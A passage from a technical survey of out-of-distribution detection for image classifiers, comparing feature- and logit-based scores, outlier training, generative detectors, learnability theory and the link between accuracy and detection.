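$$\hat h = \frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert_2}.$$

Normalising scales each feature vector to length 1, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8) and only direction matters. On SwinV2-B, this reduced the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also tested the network on 17 sets of simple synthetic images, counting an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure, and normalising reduced the number of failures from ten to zero. Over the 44 networks and five OOD sets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, with improvements on 41 networks. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs whose feature lengths were already well behaved, so normalising only discarded information.

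Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of a class. Suppose the dogs' features form two separate clumps, one for puppies and one for adults. The class mean falls in the gap between them, so a Mahalanobis score would treat an image in the gap as typical, even if no training image is nearby. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, instead compare the new image's normalised features with those of every training image and take the distance to the $k$-th closest:

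$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)}\rVert_2.$$

A larger $k$ makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. "Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" uses $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100, chosen with validation data. The system must store a feature vector for each training image. For ImageNet-1k and a ResNet-50, which produces 2,048 four-byte features per image, that takes roughly 10 gigabytes.

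On a CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, but the results differed widely between test sets. The Mahalanobis distance was much better on house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%) and much worse on photographs of places (83.5% against 47.8%). In Müller and Hein's comparison, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 48.9%, much worse than Mahalanobis++.

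### Reshaping features and combining them with logits

Some methods alter the features before computing a score from the outputs. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, found that OOD images often produced extremely high values in a few features of a ResNet-50, which could then push up the logits. ReAct limits every feature to a ceiling $c$, recomputes the logits and usually takes their energy:

$$\bar h_i = \min(h_i, c), \qquad \bar z_k = w_k\cdot \bar h + b_k, \qquad S_{\text{ReAct}}(x) = \log\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}.$$

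Suppose the leading class has weights (1, 1, 2) and no bias. A familiar image with features (0.8, 0.9, 1.2) gets a logit of 4.1, and an unfamiliar one with features (0.4, 0.9, 6) gets 13.3. Capping each feature at 1 lowers the logits to 3.7 and 3.3, so the familiar image now scores higher.

Sun, Guo and Li tuned the ceiling by testing seven values, with random noise as the validation images. They chose the 90th percentile, the value that 90% of features on familiar images fall below. On ImageNet, this lowered the average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 58.4% to 31.4%. With the ceiling at the 65th percentile, FPR95 rose to 74.6% because clipping removed too much useful information. Clipping at the 90th percentile also reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but a system can avoid this loss by using the unclipped features to choose the label.

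These gains do not carry over to every network, even with the same architecture. On a more accurate ResNet-50 (80.9%), Müller and Hein found that the energy score accepted 95.9% of OOD images without ReAct and 99.4% with it, while plain confidence accepted 72.0%.

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines evidence from features and logits because the last layer discards information. When there are more features than classes, the features can change in some directions without changing any logit, so an image can have unusual features but ordinary logits. A score based on features alone can detect such an image, but it may ignore how well the image matches any particular class.

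1. Shift the feature vectors so that the last layer needs no bias, and find the $D$ directions that account for most of the training features' size. *In or Out?* uses $D=1000$ for networks with at least 2,048 features and $D=512$ for those with 768 to 2,048.
2. Remove those directions from the new image's feature vector. The remainder is the residual $r$, which should be short for familiar images.
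3. Multiply the length of the residual by a constant $\alpha$, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the maximum logit on training images. This gives a logit for an invented "unknown" class.
4. Apply the softmax to the original logits and the new one together. The higher the probability of "unknown", the less familiar the image.

Ranking images by this probability is equivalent to using the detection score

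$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha\lVert r\rVert_2,$$

which is the energy score minus a penalty for unusual features. Suppose two images both have logits (10, 2, 1), $\alpha$ is 1.5, and the residuals have lengths 2 and 8. Confidence, maximum logit and energy cannot distinguish the images, but their ViM scores are about 7 and −2. The probability of "unknown" is 0.001 for the first and 0.88 for the second.

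Wang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD sets with BiT, a large convolutional network, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier score they tested.

The table summarises what each score requires. The last column gives the average FPR95 from Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 ImageNet networks.

| Score | What it reads for a new image | What it needs beforehand | Setting to choose | Average FPR95 |
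| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | softmax values | nothing | none | 52.7% |
| Maximum logit | logits | nothing | none | 49.0% |
| Energy | logits | nothing | none in the usual form | 53.0% |
| Energy with ReAct | features and last layer | typical feature values | ceiling | 51.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | features | all training features | $k$ | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis | features | class means and covariance | none | 42.5% |
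| ViM | features and logits | main directions and $\alpha$ | $D$ | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | features | class means and covariance, normalised | none | 34.9% |

All of them also need familiar images to set the threshold. The result that puts Mahalanobis++ ahead comes from the paper that proposed it, but it has some independent support. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of tests, more often than any other. On smaller image collections such as CIFAR-10, it usually beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance but was rarely among the leading scores.

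### Scores for vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP contains one network for images and another for text, trained so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. To classify an image, the user supplies a list of class names, and the model chooses the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. An image is OOD in this setting if it shows nothing on the list, even if CLIP's training data contained thousands of similar pictures.

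Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, write the main scores in a common form. Let $v$ be the image's vector and $t$ a name's vector, both scaled to length 1. Their similarity is

$$a(x,t) = \exp(v\cdot t/\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature, set to 0.01, that magnifies small differences. Maximum concept matching (MCM) uses only the vectors $t_1,\dots,t_C$ of the known names:

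$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_c \frac{a(x,t_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} a(x,t_j)}.$$

This is softmax confidence with similarities in place of logits, so it too depends only on differences. NegLabel adds a list of negative names. Let $A_{\text{known}}$ be the sum of $a(x,t)$ over all the known names and $A_{\text{neg}}$ the sum over all the negative ones. The score is the share of the total similarity that falls on the known names:

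$$S_{\text{Neg}}(x) = \frac{A_{\text{known}}}{A_{\text{known}}+A_{\text{neg}}}.$$

Suppose the known names are "cat" and "dog", and a photograph of an aeroplane has values of $v\cdot t$ of 0.20 for "cat" and 0.17 for "dog". MCM divides these values by 0.01, which turns the difference of 0.03 into 3 and gives a score of 0.95. The score is high even though the image matches both names poorly, because MCM compares the image only with the known names. If "airliner" is on the negative list with a value of 0.26, the NegLabel score is only 0.003.

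NegLabel takes its negative names from WordNet, a large database of English words, and selects those least similar to the known names. This keeps "kitten" off the negative list, where it could cause cats to be rejected. However, it may also leave out "fox" and "wolf", the names most useful for rejecting near-OOD animals. A later method, EOE, uses a language model to generate plausible unfamiliar categories instead. Both methods need only text, not training images, but their results depend on which names are on the list.

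### Changing how the network trains

If retraining is possible, developers can teach the network to respond differently to unfamiliar images. The best-known way is outlier exposure, which adds a large collection of unlabelled images of other things to the training data. For each known image $x$ with label $y$ and each outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x').$$

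The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second term is smallest when the network gives all $K$ classes equal probability on the outlier, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. After training, the network's confidence can serve as the detection score.

Liu and colleagues compared outlier exposure with a version that penalises known images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. The average FPR95 over six test sets was 51.0% for the confidence score without outlier training, 8.5% with outlier exposure and 3.3% with the energy version.

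These gains are much larger than post-hoc scores usually bring, but they depend on the outliers. Liu and colleagues removed CIFAR images from the web collection, but such a broad collection probably still contained scenes and textures similar to those in the test sets. A factory camera or a medical scanner may capture things unlike anything in the available outlier collections, and the CIFAR-10 results don't show how well the training would work in those cases.

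Changing the main training objective, without adding outliers, has had less consistent effects. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, compared four objectives:

- Cross-entropy raises the softmax probability of the correct class.
- Prototype loss pulls each image's features towards a learned central point for its class.
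- Triplet loss makes images of the same class closer to each other than to images of other classes, by a set margin.
- Average precision (AP) loss ranks images of a class above all others on that class's score.

They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each objective on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and tested it on the OpenOOD test sets. The detection score for triplet loss was the distance to the nearest training image. The other objectives were scored by confidence or entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. The table gives the average AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD images.

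| Objective | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet-200, near / far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 88.2% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 80.5% | 83.5% / 91.2% |
| Prototype | 87.9% / 91.3% | 80.0% / 79.9% | 80.8% / 89.7% |
| Triplet | 88.9% / 92.3% | 77.0% / 80.5% | 74.4% / 84.7% |
| Average precision | 88.8% / 92.3% | 79.3% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 90.5% |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent training loss. Triplet loss did well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200 its classification accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to form when there are many varied classes.

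The experiment paired each training objective with its own score, so it can't isolate the effect of training. It also used only one architecture and left out the stronger post-hoc scores. Training can matter a great deal with a suitable score. In the nearest-neighbour study, Sun and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with supervised contrastive learning, which draws images of the same class together and pushes other classes away. The nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 11.1% on that network, compared with 29.2% on the one trained with cross-entropy.

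### How to choose

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, and found that no score was best for every version. Scores based on outputs or on particular patterns of activation degraded more under some modern training techniques, such as blending pairs of training images. Scores based on distances or other statistics of the features were more stable.

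Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best family of scores also depends on the type of image to be rejected. On a convolutional network trained from scratch, confidence and similar scores were best at catching misclassified familiar images, energy and maximum logit did well on near-OOD images, and several feature-based scores did best on far-OOD images. On fine-tuned ViTs, the top scores on OOD images varied more and often included residual-based scores such as ViM.

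They also tried to predict which scores would suit a network from the geometry of its training features, without using OOD images. They trained the predictor on one convolutional architecture and used it to shortlist about eight of the 22 scores for another. The gap in performance between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 36% to 65% smaller than with random shortlists of the same size, but a user would still have to find the best of the eight. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned ViTs, the predicted shortlists were about as good as random ones.

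Which scores you can use depends on your access to the network and its data. If an online service returns only class probabilities, you can calculate confidence or entropy, but not the maximum logit or energy, because the softmax removes the overall level of the logits. If the service returns logits, the maximum logit is worth comparing with confidence and needs no extra data.

If a developer has access to a large ImageNet network's features and labelled training images, Mahalanobis++ is a sensible first score to try, and ViM is a good second. Without the original training set, the developer could estimate the means and covariance from newly labelled familiar images, but would need many of them. For a network with 2,048 features, the developer needs more than 2,048 images to invert the covariance matrix, and far more to estimate it reliably. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't require a covariance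 matrix, but it still needs familiar images that cover the variety within each class.

For a CLIP classifier, NegLabel is an option when someone can name the kinds of unfamiliar things that might appear. Outlier exposure makes sense when the developer can retrain the network and has pictures of those things. If the main aim is to catch wrong answers on known classes, confidence is still the score that others need to outperform.

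The tester should run the score that looks most suitable alongside confidence on the actual network, since published averages can hide failures as severe as ReAct's on the more accurate ResNet-50. If the tester also uses the test images to choose the score or its settings, the final measurement needs a separate set of OOD images.

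## What the scores cannot tell apart

Running several scores protects against choosing a bad one, but some unfamiliar images are missed by all of them. Li and colleagues argue that we should expect this, because detectors built on an ordinary classifier measure the wrong thing. The user wants to know whether an image comes from outside the training distribution. A score computed from the logits measures how unsure the network is about which known label fits, and a score computed from the features measures how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. Both often correlate with unfamiliarity, but the network can be confident about an unfamiliar image with ordinary features, and unsure about a familiar image with unusual ones.

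### Dogs that pass for cats

To show the problem with features, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. When they tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Fur and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, and dogs have both, so the network could classify its training images without learning how cats differ from dogs. The dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats in a plot of the two directions in which the features varied most.

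Scores based on logits failed in a similar way. A small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly the same as for real trucks. Larger networks also accepted many unfamiliar images. Across 14 ImageNet-1k classifiers and three OOD sets, the average FPR95 for confidence was 66.5%.

The opposite error can occur when a photograph shows several known classes at once, as many in ImageNet do. A picture of a desk, for example, may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor. The network then has low confidence in any one label, although the picture is in-distribution. Li and colleagues used human annotations to pick out such photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1k. Scores based on logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. Some users may want to reject pictures with several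 objects, as in the earlier example of the knife and the hat, but they could not tell from a low score whether a picture showed a crowded desk or an unknown object.

The problem may be worse when all the training images come from one domain. If every image is an X-ray, the features that mark it as an X-ray don't help to tell one disease from another. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that if training keeps only what the labels require, the network's features end up with no information about the domain. Real networks probably keep more than that. But the paper also reports that detectors which do well on CIFAR and ImageNet fail badly at spotting images from other domains when the network has trained only on medical, satellite or agricultural images. A photograph of a cat may therefore get past the detector on an X-ray classifier, even though it is far-OOD.

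### What a detector could do if it knew what was coming

A detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score uses them badly. To distinguish these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an Oracle, on the features of both ID and OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same two sources. Even with this training, which no real detector gets, the Oracle confused some ID and OOD images on the harder sets.

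They call this remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong. The Oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space, so a more flexible classifier might separate some of the images the Oracle confuses.

The other part of the error comes from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the ID and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best result, and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the ViTs, it nearly matched the Oracle's.

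Irrelevant features can hide a large shift in a relevant one. Suppose a network has 768 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 on familiar images, and an unfamiliar image is shifted by 4 in just one of them. That feature alone would nearly always reveal the image. But the squared distance over all 768 features has a standard deviation of about 39 among familiar images, and the shift adds only 16 on average. If we keep only 32 features, including the shifted one, the standard deviation falls to 8, so the shift adds an average of two standard deviations.

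It is hard to know which directions to keep. On one ViT, the 32 directions chosen with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of textures and of iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs. Getting the 10-point gain therefore requires already having examples of the images to reject, and the score on the test set used to choose the directions would overstate how well the detector works on other unfamiliar images.

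In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found the same kind of gap in features that recorded how a network's internal representation changed when random parts of it were switched off. In 19 settings across seven datasets, a linear classifier trained on labelled OOD examples reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted to ID data alone matched it.

Balachandran's work also shows that this gap does not explain every failure. On a set of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. The network had trained on memos, the supposedly unknown class, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC was 91.1%.

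### Datasets on which the scores swap places

Each score measures only a stand-in for unfamiliarity, so the arrangement of the data determines which one works. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with two toy datasets of points in a plane. It compares the confidence of a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training point. Either method could classify the familiar test points perfectly in both datasets.

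In one dataset, the OOD points lie far from all the training points and from the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so confidence was higher for every OOD point than for any familiar one. Confidence had an AUROC of 0%, and distance from the training points had an AUROC of 100%.

In the other dataset, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, where confidence is low, and confidence has an AUROC of 100%. The familiar points are widely scattered, and a few lie right next to the OOD points. Distance has an AUROC of 32.5%, because many familiar points are further from their nearest neighbour than the OOD points are.

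Real images gave less extreme results, but no method was best in every test. Tajwar and colleagues tested a ResNet-34 on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, and the Mahalanobis distance beat confidence on 14 of them. When they used only a tenth of the training images, it beat confidence on seven. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix from so few images.

Different distance scores can also disagree. In *phepy*, Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026) scattered training points along a straight line in one test and around a wavy circle in another. The Mahalanobis distance worked very well on the line but failed on the circle, because the average of points around a circle falls in the empty middle, as the average dog fell between the puppies and the adults in the earlier example. A detector based on the local density of training points handled both shapes.

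A score can separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones without showing what makes them unfamiliar. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* compared several detectors on a CIFAR-10 task, with OOD images that included handwritten digits, butterflies, flipped photographs and adversarial images. AUROC was high throughout, but the scores for different kinds of OOD image overlapped heavily. Even a classifier trained on the scores identified the kind of image much less accurately than the AUROCs might suggest.

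### Do the usual remedies help?

The most obvious remedy is to start from a network that has learned more. A network trained on a huge and varied set of images is more likely to have learned how cats differ from dogs, whatever labels it later has to assign. Li and colleagues tested networks up to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large model trained on internet-scale data without labels. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit's FPR95 fell from 80.4% with a ResNet-50 to 44.8% with the DINOv2 model. But even the Oracle's AUROC there was still more than 5 percentage points below 100%, and the best of six ordinary scores remained well behind the Oracle.

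Pretraining may help partly because the pretraining data include the "unknown" classes. ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining. Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, with little change in accuracy. This is an advantage if the pretraining data cover what the network will encounter in use, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the network detects objects that were also absent from pretraining.

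When Li and colleagues used outlier exposure to train a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about a set of outlier images, the network got better at detecting most of the new classes they tried, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The training also reduced accuracy on images of known classes under covariate shift by more than 10%. This is a serious drawback for a system that has to work in bad weather or with a new camera.

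Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods check whether several networks, or several settings of one network's weights, disagree about an image even though they fit the training data about equally well. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, although unfamiliar images remain just as unfamiliar. To show this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to the fixed features of a ResNet-18. With more training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection worsened, approaching a single network's performance.

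When the features are fixed, enough data leaves only one best last layer, so there is no room for disagreement. Whole networks can still disagree however much data they see. In the coloured-digit experiment described earlier, for example, a rule based on colour and a rule based on shape fit every possible training image equally well. The objection therefore doesn't rule out ensembles of separately trained networks. But these networks may not disagree about a particular unfamiliar image. If they all tell cats from trucks by the fur, they will all call the dog a cat.

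### Generative models

A generative model learns the distribution of the training images themselves, without needing labels, and many such models can estimate how probable an image is. This seems closer to what the user wants to know. If a share $\pi$ of the images in use are OOD, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an image $x$ is one of them:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{\Pr(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{OOD}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}.$$

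A generative model of the training data estimates only $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$. As Li and colleagues point out, this alone does not determine the ratio.

They give an example in which the data are single numbers. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, although unfamiliar numbers are often near 2 and rarely near −2. Using this density as the detection score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. If we move the model's centre far to the left, it describes the familiar data badly, but it ranks smaller numbers as more familiar, and the AUROC rises to 92.1%, the best possible. If the unfamiliar numbers had been centred on −2 instead, the same move would have reduced the AUROC to 7.9%. We can improve on the perfect model only if we know where the unfamiliar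 data lie.

Density also depends on distinctions that may not matter to the user. Suppose half of the training photographs show dogs, split evenly among 1,000 breeds, and half show cats, split evenly among ten. A model that captures the breeds will assign each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so it may rank ordinary dogs as far less familiar than cats.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real features. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a simple generative model of a network's features, with one Gaussian cluster per class. To make this model worse, they moved its covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As the model's fit to familiar images worsened, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose.

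Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, have a similar problem. A natural detection score is how accurately the model restores an image after noise is added. In Li and colleagues' test, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on textures, because it often restored them accurately despite never having trained on them.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, proved that this ranking can be reversed even for a perfect denoiser. In their example, familiar images lie on two parallel sheets and unfamiliar ones lie on a plane halfway between. Heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the denoiser's best estimate is the average of the two. That estimate falls close to the middle plane, so the denoiser restores unfamiliar images better than familiar ones. With less noise, it restores familiar images better.

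Their own detector combines restoration error with a measure of how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes in the image. Across 12 pairs of datasets, it had an average AUROC of 89.7%, compared with 58.4% for the likelihood of a diffusion model. It used no OOD images for tuning. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, however, its AUROC was only 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and 54.4% on photographs of faces.

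Generative models detect unfamiliar images better when they are fitted to the features of large pretrained networks instead of to pixels. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) fitted diffusion models to the features that three such networks produced for CIFAR-10 images, and no single network was enough. The table shows AUROCs for the better of two versions of each.

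| Source of the features | New classes (CIFAR-100) | House numbers | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 84.1% | 97.7% | 90.7% |
| DINOv2 | 96.4% | 86.8% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 76.2% | 98.1% |

DINOv2's training tends to make its features insensitive to corruptions, so they are hardly useful for detecting them. Bhuyan's combined detector ranks each likelihood against those of familiar images and uses the lowest rank, so a low likelihood from one network is enough to flag an image. It had an AUROC of at least 94% on these three sets and on textures.

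This is strong evidence that good detection is possible without OOD examples, at least around CIFAR-10. It fits Li and colleagues' argument better than it may appear to, since the features came from networks that had learned about far more than ten classes. However, each network added to cover another kind of shift makes the others a little less sensitive, because each must reject fewer familiar images to keep the total the same. If any of three independent detectors can reject an image, each may reject only 1.7% of familiar images to keep the total at 5%.

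### Impossible or merely unsolved?

Whether better methods could close the remaining gap is partly a mathematical question. Fang, Li and colleagues studied it using learning theory in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and extended the results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They start with a collection of possible situations, each consisting of an ID distribution and an OOD distribution. The task is learnable if some procedure, given enough ID examples and no OOD examples, gets as close as we like to the best available rule in every situation.

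No procedure can do this if the collection includes every possible situation, because the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can produce some of the same images. Suppose a certain kind of image makes up 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 10 of every 1,000 images in use are unfamiliar, 99 images of this kind will be familiar and 5 unfamiliar, so the system should accept them. If 500 of every 1,000 are unfamiliar, 50 will be familiar and 250 unfamiliar, so it should reject them. The training images are the same in both cases, so the system can't learn from them which rule is right.

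Detection can still fail without such overlap, because any finite training set leaves gaps between its images. An image that falls in a gap might be a rare example from the familiar distribution, or it might come from the unfamiliar one. Fang and colleagues proved that if the number of possible inputs is infinite, the task remains unlearnable for a broad class of rules, including those that fully connected networks of a fixed size can represent.

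This theorem technically doesn't apply to digital images, because there are finitely many of them, about $10^{7398}$ at the size of a CIFAR photograph. This exception has little practical value because it requires a network large enough to represent almost any division of those images into familiar and unfamiliar, and it doesn't guarantee good results from a realistic number of training images.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allowed any detection rule and let the number of examples needed depend on the situation. They found that even then, having no overlap between the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images was not enough to guarantee that the task could be learned, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Several further assumptions did make it learnable.

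| Assumption about ID and OOD data | Learnable? | Can we fix the number of examples in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No overlap | no | no |
| A gap of at least a known size | yes | yes, if the ID region has limited size |
| No overlap, and either distribution has a smooth density | yes | yes, if the ID region has limited size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (no holes or dents) | no, in two or more dimensions | no |
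| No overlap, convex ID region, and ID data have a density | yes | no |

When there is a gap, so that unfamiliar images are always more than a distance $\tau$ from familiar ones, a detector can simply accept an image that lies within $\tau$ of some training image and reject any other. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar image, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues likewise showed that nearest-neighbour detection works under such a gap, with some further conditions, given enough training images. The number needed can be very large. A square of width $10\tau$ contains 100 cells of width $\tau$, but a ten-dimensional cube of the same width contains 10 billion, and a training set may need examples in most of them.

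These theorems rule out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar image, and Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different algorithms. A good detector may still be possible for a particular hospital or factory, where someone knows something about the images that might appear. Far-OOD detection is learnable under the gap assumption. For near-OOD images, where the distributions may overlap, Fang and colleagues call the theory an open question.

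The answer also depends on what the developer can change. If a network gives photographs of dogs and cats the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them, even though their pixels differ clearly. Detecting dogs may be close to impossible for a developer who must use the aeroplane, cat and truck network as it stands, but DINOv2's 96.4% on CIFAR-100 suggests that replacing the network's features would give a much better chance.

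## Whether a more accurate network notices unfamiliar images better

A network's features limit what any score can detect, so the choice of network matters as well as the choice of score. Developers usually pick the network with the highest test accuracy, and many expect it to detect unfamiliar images better too. Test accuracy doesn't measure this ability, but the two could still improve together, for instance because richer features help with both.

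### Evidence that the two rise together

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) made an influential case that more accurate networks are better at noticing unfamiliar images. They trained small convolutional networks on some of a dataset's classes, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and used the rest as unknown classes. Across several datasets and three training methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 means that one rises with the other in a perfectly straight line.

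Differences between the datasets could account for much of this. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and unknown digits are easy to detect. Both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Pooling the two datasets produces a correlation even if accuracy doesn't affect detection within either one. A second test avoided this problem by having every network classify the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes closely related to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

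Vaze and colleagues also tested how better training of their small network affected detection. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, confidence had scored an AUROC of 57.7% in earlier work. Longer training, more varied image distortions and label smoothing (slightly softened training labels) raised this to 82.7%. A specialised detection method with similar improvements did no better on average than the maximum logit of the well-trained ordinary network. Papers on new methods often did not report their networks' accuracy, so some of their reported gains may have come from better classifiers.

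The theoretical explanation is weaker because it relies on calibration, which concerns only images like the training data. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct. Training with cross-entropy on unlimited data would produce a calibrated network, and Vaze and colleagues expect more accurate networks to come closer to this. Low confidence would then be a better sign of an unknown class. But a network could be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still classify an aeroplane with any level of confidence.

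Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, tested 525 public ImageNet-1k classifiers on unknown classes from ImageNet-21k, which they graded by difficulty. They mainly used confidence as the detection score. More accurate networks tended to detect unknown classes better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and AUROC. This correlation is 1 if the two measures rank the networks in the same order, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

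Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the difficulty of the unknown classes, so accuracy is a weak guide for choosing between leading networks. A better guide within that group was how well a network's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.77. Li and colleagues saw a similar change on ImageNet-OOD. AUROC rose almost in proportion to accuracy among weaker networks, but it varied more from about 75% accuracy upwards, where the pretraining data mattered more.

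Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks whose training differed in only one way. Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, consistently improved detection and was the most helpful change for most of the harder classes. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more with the easiest classes, but those networks had already trained on the classes treated as unknown in the test.

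A group of ViTs did best overall, and one of them, ViT-L/32-384, led at every level of difficulty. ViTs trained in some other ways lacked this advantage, even with similar amounts of data. Müller and Hein likewise found in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) that the type of pretraining strongly affects how well ViTs detect OOD images and which detector suits them. The best version of CLIP beat 96% of the other models on average but fell below the median on the hardest classes. Galil and colleagues suspect that this is due to similar names, such as "monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly", which share a word.

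### One architecture, trained in 56 ways

In these comparisons, the more accurate network often also had a different architecture, size or set of pretraining images. Krumpl and colleagues removed those differences in the comparison described earlier by using 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet. Some were trained on adversarial images, others on photographs distorted in various ways, and others learned most of their features without labels. The eight OOD sets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images. The researchers retuned the detectors' settings for each network because the default settings usually suit standard training.

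Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard network's 76.19%, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.082, and over all 56 networks it was 0.04. Most of the networks in the lower-accuracy group had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits. That training may therefore explain the improvement as much as accuracy does.

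The figure of −0.082 understates the decline for the average detector, because Krumpl and colleagues calculated it across the results of all the detectors, which differ greatly from one another on any given network. If we instead rank the 26 networks above 76.19% accuracy by their average AUROC, the correlation with accuracy is about −0.5. The most accurate network, at 80.9%, had an average AUROC of 74%, about the same as an adversarially trained network with an accuracy of 56%.

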